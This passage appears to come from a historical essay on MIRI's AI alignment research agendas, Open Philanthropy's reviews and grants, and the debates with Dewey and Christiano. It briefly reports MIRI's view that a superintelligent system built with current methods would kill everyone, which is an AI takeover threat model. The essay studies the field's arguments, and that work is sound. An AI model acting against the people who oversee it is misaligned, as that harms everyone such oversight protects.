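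Focusing on task-directed systems narrowed the problem of values. A system meant to build a million houses needs a standard for a good house, which its operators can help to set. A system meant to do whatever people would want after long reflection needs a far more complete account of human values. Taylor hoped the more modest system would be enough to avert a global catastrophe, after which people could work on more ambitious ones with less time pressure. This narrower focus may be why normative uncertainty, a heading in the 2014 agenda, has no counterpart among the eight topics of 2016.

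MIRI also expected the new topics to make it easier to work with machine-learning researchers than its recent logic papers had. In its announcement, MIRI thanked Olah, Amodei and Steinhardt for valuable discussion. Their own list came out seven weeks later.

Taylor and colleagues kept two of the three groups from the 2014 agenda, value specification and error tolerance, and treated highly reliable agent design as a separate programme. They described Concrete Problems as more concrete than either of MIRI's lists, and considered both it and the 2014 agenda valuable.

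Like Concrete Problems, MIRI's 2016 machine learning agenda assumes that advanced systems will learn in much the same way as current ones. But its method is closer to that of the 2014 agenda. Taylor said in October 2016 that MIRI's problems had the form "if we had capability X, how would we achieve outcome Y?" Soares's thought experiment had the same form, but it imagined a computer the size of Jupiter, while the 2016 agenda imagined a very powerful learning algorithm. Nobody had such an algorithm, so researchers couldn't test their answers directly.

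In its strategy update that August, MIRI (2016) forecast only "modest progress" on the machine-learning agenda and said it was hard to tell whether there would be big breakthroughs.

### Open Philanthropy's review

Open Philanthropy, a funder, produced the most thorough outside assessment. In 2016 it asked MIRI for its best work of the previous 18 months and received five papers or results. Four dealt with logical uncertainty and one with reasoning about computations like one's own, so all five belonged to highly reliable agent design.

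Four technical advisers and eight outside academics reviewed the work. The advisers were Christiano, Steinhardt, Olah and Amodei, who co-wrote Concrete Problems with two others. Daniel Dewey, who co-wrote the FLI priorities document and had joined Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours on MIRI's agenda. The group then met for a day to compare impressions.

The reviewers found most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The exception was a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on a proof system that reasons about itself. Its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written it. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. Its advisers generally doubted that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial to reducing the risks of advanced AI. They agreed strongly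 that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave it $500,000 for one year. It thought one could make a case for any sum between nothing and $1.5 million a year. It cited several reasons to give something: its own uncertainty, the shortage of people working on the subject, and MIRI's early role in explaining the problem of aligning an AI's values with people's. Its reasons against giving more included MIRI's lack of experience with machine learning and a style of communication that had made some mainstream researchers reluctant to be associated with the subject. It did not thoroughly review MIRI's machine-learning agenda, because MIRI had done so little work on it.

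MIRI (2016) welcomed the award as its largest grant to date. MIRI had predicted that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed, whether or not the work was good, without much more discussion than they had time for. Its staff later accepted that some of the proofs were easy, and said that one had taken less than a week, but they were impressed by the thinking that led Scott Garrabrant to the right question. Some good mathematics does fit this description, but it gives an outsider little basis for judging the work, since a lukewarm review would not show whether the work was good.

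The review is better evidence about MIRI's progress than about the relevance of its research. Outside academics helped to judge the progress, while the advisers and Open Philanthropy's staff judged the relevance. All four advisers had just published a different list of priorities, Concrete Problems, so their doubts about MIRI's theory are not independent of that paper. Christiano, the most favourable of the four, had thought about the subject longest and had worked with MIRI.

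The sample was also narrow. It favoured newer staff, at Open Philanthropy's request. MIRI considered logical induction its most impressive result, but it was not yet written up, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it. The sample contained nothing on corrigibility or value specification, so the verdict on the papers covers only one of the 2014 agenda's three groups of problems.

### Dewey's doubts

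Dewey gave his own reasons in 2017. He had helped put the same theoretical problems on the FLI list two years earlier, and he still agreed with MIRI that AIXI and causal decision theory were unsatisfactory accounts of how an AI system should reason. He also agreed that people should worry about any advanced system they couldn't describe well enough to be confident it was aligned. But he doubted that MIRI's theory would provide that description.

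He had looked for cases in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a fault in a real AI system, and had found none. He thought AIXI was a telling example, because it was close to what MIRI wanted but had not been applicable to real systems. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered this much weaker support than MIRI's case needed.

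Few AI researchers had taken up the theory, which Dewey also counted against it, although some supported MIRI's work on corrigibility and values. He acknowledged that a lack of supporters can be misleading, because few philosophers had taken up MIRI's decision theory either, even though he believed it was a significant advance in philosophy.

Because of these two doubts, he estimated about a 20 per cent chance that a mature theory would significantly help researchers build aligned systems, supposing they did little other alignment research. He then lowered this to 10 per cent because he thought it more promising to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. He still wanted somebody to continue the work, since hardly anyone else would fund it, and thought MIRI was about the right size to do it.

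Soares replied that MIRI chose problems such as logical uncertainty to gain a general understanding of how systems reason, which he expected to help with many failures at once rather than prevent one in particular. He also worried about design choices that look small at the time. For example, in the early 1970s the designers of the C programming language marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and decades later that choice was still a major source of security flaws.

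The example shows how long an early mistake can last. But programmers learned how harmful this one was by running software, and Dewey was relying on that kind of learning. He thought that if a missing theory mattered, some failures in earlier systems would probably reveal it. Soares thought a serious flaw was more likely to produce a system that didn't work, or one that its developers could see was misaligned but couldn't fix, than to end in catastrophe.

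### Christiano's case for known methods

In November 2016 Paul Christiano argued that the largest share of alignment research should go to what he called *prosaic AGI*, a system that can replicate human behaviour but is built without fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. He gave this more than a 10 per cent chance and thought that, if it was possible, it could well happen within 10 to 20 years.

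Christiano accepted that researchers in 2016 didn't know the details of such a system, but he thought this held them back less than it seemed to. If the most likely of several possible designs has a 25 per cent chance of being the right one, knowing the right design in advance would make the work at most four times as productive as simply assuming the most likely one. Researchers could start from methods they already had, so on this argument his approach no more needed to wait for the design of AGI than MIRI's theory did.

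MIRI's main objection was that such systems might be impossible to align. Soares wrote in October 2016 that people could align only a small fraction of all possible smarter-than-human systems. He thought developers were unlikely to build one of them unless they understood in a principled way how their systems reasoned.

Christiano replied that it is very hard to know that a problem has no solution, because the claim covers every method anyone might think of. He argued that trying to align these systems would be worthwhile even if MIRI was right. From strong evidence that nobody could align them, people would learn that they couldn't catch up after building one and would have to coordinate to avoid a disaster.

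Yudkowsky (2016) had already warned that experiments might not settle such disagreements in time. He was responding to the suggestion that experience would show which problems were hard for learning systems. If early systems showed faults, an optimist might expect better prediction to fix them, and Yudkowsky feared that the world might end before anyone found out whether the optimist was right.

Christiano chose the right kind of system to study. Developers still build the most capable systems of 2026 by training large neural networks, and Open Philanthropy's advisers expected MIRI's theory to help least with such systems. That doesn't settle whether anyone can align them once they are much more capable than people.

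### What became of MIRI's lists

Taylor stopped working on the machine-learning agenda in 2017 and explained why in a personal statement. She and her colleagues had made little progress, mainly because the problems were very hard. They had chosen the problems because these looked important and plausibly solvable, rather than because anyone had a strong sense of how to solve them. For several problems, they had only a flawed existing method and a vague feeling that people do better.

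She thought the theoretical problems of 2014 had gone better for this reason. Before logical induction, for example, researchers could already guess that some method would give good probabilities in the long run, and they could recognise one when they saw it. By contrast, it wasn't clear how to state the environmental goals problem mathematically. She added that she preferred theory to experiments, which didn't suit these problems.

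By MIRI's own criteria, the topics were important but not tractable, at least for a few people working with pen and paper. Other researchers made progress on some of them through experiments, as DeepMind did with impact penalties in gridworlds. MIRI staff later said they still returned to the topics occasionally but mostly didn't find them tractable enough for a major effort. The agenda by Taylor and colleagues appeared as a book chapter in 2020, three years after its lead author moved on.

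MIRI's funding grew in the meantime. In 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $3.75 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017). That is $1.25 million a year, close to the figure it had turned down in 2016. By then MIRI had published its full paper on logical induction. In February 2019 Open Philanthropy granted a further $2,652,500 over two years, though it saw the basic arguments for and against much as before (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2019).

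In November 2018 MIRI announced that it had begun new lines of research and would keep most of the results private by default. Two years later it reported that this work had largely failed, meaning that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. Outsiders can't learn much about the lists of 2014 and 2016 from that failure, because the new research was distinct from the earlier theory and MIRI never published most of it.

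Soares had published a "very ambitious" benchmark for MIRI, which was to develop a fully naturalised AIXI (an ideal agent that is part of the world it reasons about) by 2020. MIRI didn't announce one, which is evidence that the problem was harder than he had hoped. But this doesn't support the critics' other claim, that a solution wouldn't help much with trained networks, because nobody has had a solution to try.

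In 2015 MIRI left policy work and public communication to others. In January 2024 it made them its priorities, because it considered technical research extremely unlikely to succeed in time. Yudkowsky and Soares argued in their September 2025 book, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, that a superintelligent system built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and they called for an international halt to its development.

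A sceptic can conclude from this history that MIRI chose the wrong problems and ran out of ideas, while someone who shares MIRI's outlook can conclude that this is what would happen if alignment is as hard as MIRI always thought. The call for a halt fits the second reading more naturally, since Yudkowsky and Soares want to buy time for a problem they still consider unsolved. But they chose theory in the first place because they believed the problem was that hard, so the change of strategy gives a sceptic no new reason to share that belief.
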